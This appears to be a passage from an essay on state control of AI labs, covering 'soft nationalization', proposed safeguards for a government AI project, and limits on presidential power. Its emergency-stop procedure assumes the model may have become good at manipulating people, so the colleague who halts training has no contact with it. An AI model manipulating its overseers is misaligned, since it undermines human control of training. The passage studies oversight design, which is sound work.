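The term "nationalization" is very broad, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says it can obscure as much as it clarifies. R Street uses it for equity stakes and profit-sharing, while Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* includes ordinary contracts and monitoring. In the LessWrong discussion of that paper, one reader objected that nobody would normally call contracts and monitoring nationalization, and the reply conceded the point. Another reader thought a sufficiently frightened government would find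 a way round the legal and economic obstacles to a full takeover. The reply distinguished ownership from control and said Washington may want control only over uses that affect national security.

Events at Nvidia in November show how far informal control can go. Before the board reinstated Huang, Pentagon officials discussed pressuring it with the Defense Production Act, according to a Washington Post report cited in Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. The Act has no provision for choosing a company's chief executive.

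Soft nationalization helps safety by keeping several labs and some outside critics. It could also protect the labs better against spies. But it can give officials a great deal of power without the hearings, published reasons and independent managers that Congress would probably demand before paying for a takeover.

### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes in detail how to make a state project safer, but takes no position on whether one is a good idea. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. Before each major step, such as training a model or using it inside the project, researchers would have to present evidence that the step was safe. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She doubts that anyone can yet produce convincing evidence for much more powerful models, so she expects pauses.

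She also describes an emergency stop:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and immediate danger can ask a designated colleague to halt the training run. This colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has become good at manipulating people.
2. Within about an hour, the staff member explains the reasons to internal auditors and a separate team that monitors risk.
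3. If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior official hear about it within a few more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume or extend the halt.

The president could order a halt too. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending vital intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff with less urgent concerns could raise them anonymously with a panel, through a representative, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

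Much of this depends on whether a president can dismiss the people who are supposed to check him. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. A president could also try to dismiss the members of a board created by Congress, so they would need strong protection against removal, and courts would have to uphold it.

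Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the main training and safety tests. The project could then share models almost as good as the best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such limits would be as reliable as real competition, because a powerful project might ignore them. Congress could reduce this danger by paying for at least two separate laboratories, as it did with nuclear weapons, though all would still answer to the same president.

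Limits on domestic use matter most for preventing a coup. Amodei's proposed limits on autonomous weapons and bulk data analysis could apply to a state lab as easily as to a private one. Existing law is less reassuring, because the Posse Comitatus Act generally stops the president from using the army as a police force, but the Insurrection Act gives him broad exceptions. Congress wrote both laws in the nineteenth century, when a president still had to persuade soldiers to obey.

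As further checks, Aschenbrenner proposed Senate confirmation of the project's leaders and a pact with democratic allies. He modeled the pact on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent. They kept the agreement secret from most of Congress, which passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run jointly by several governments.
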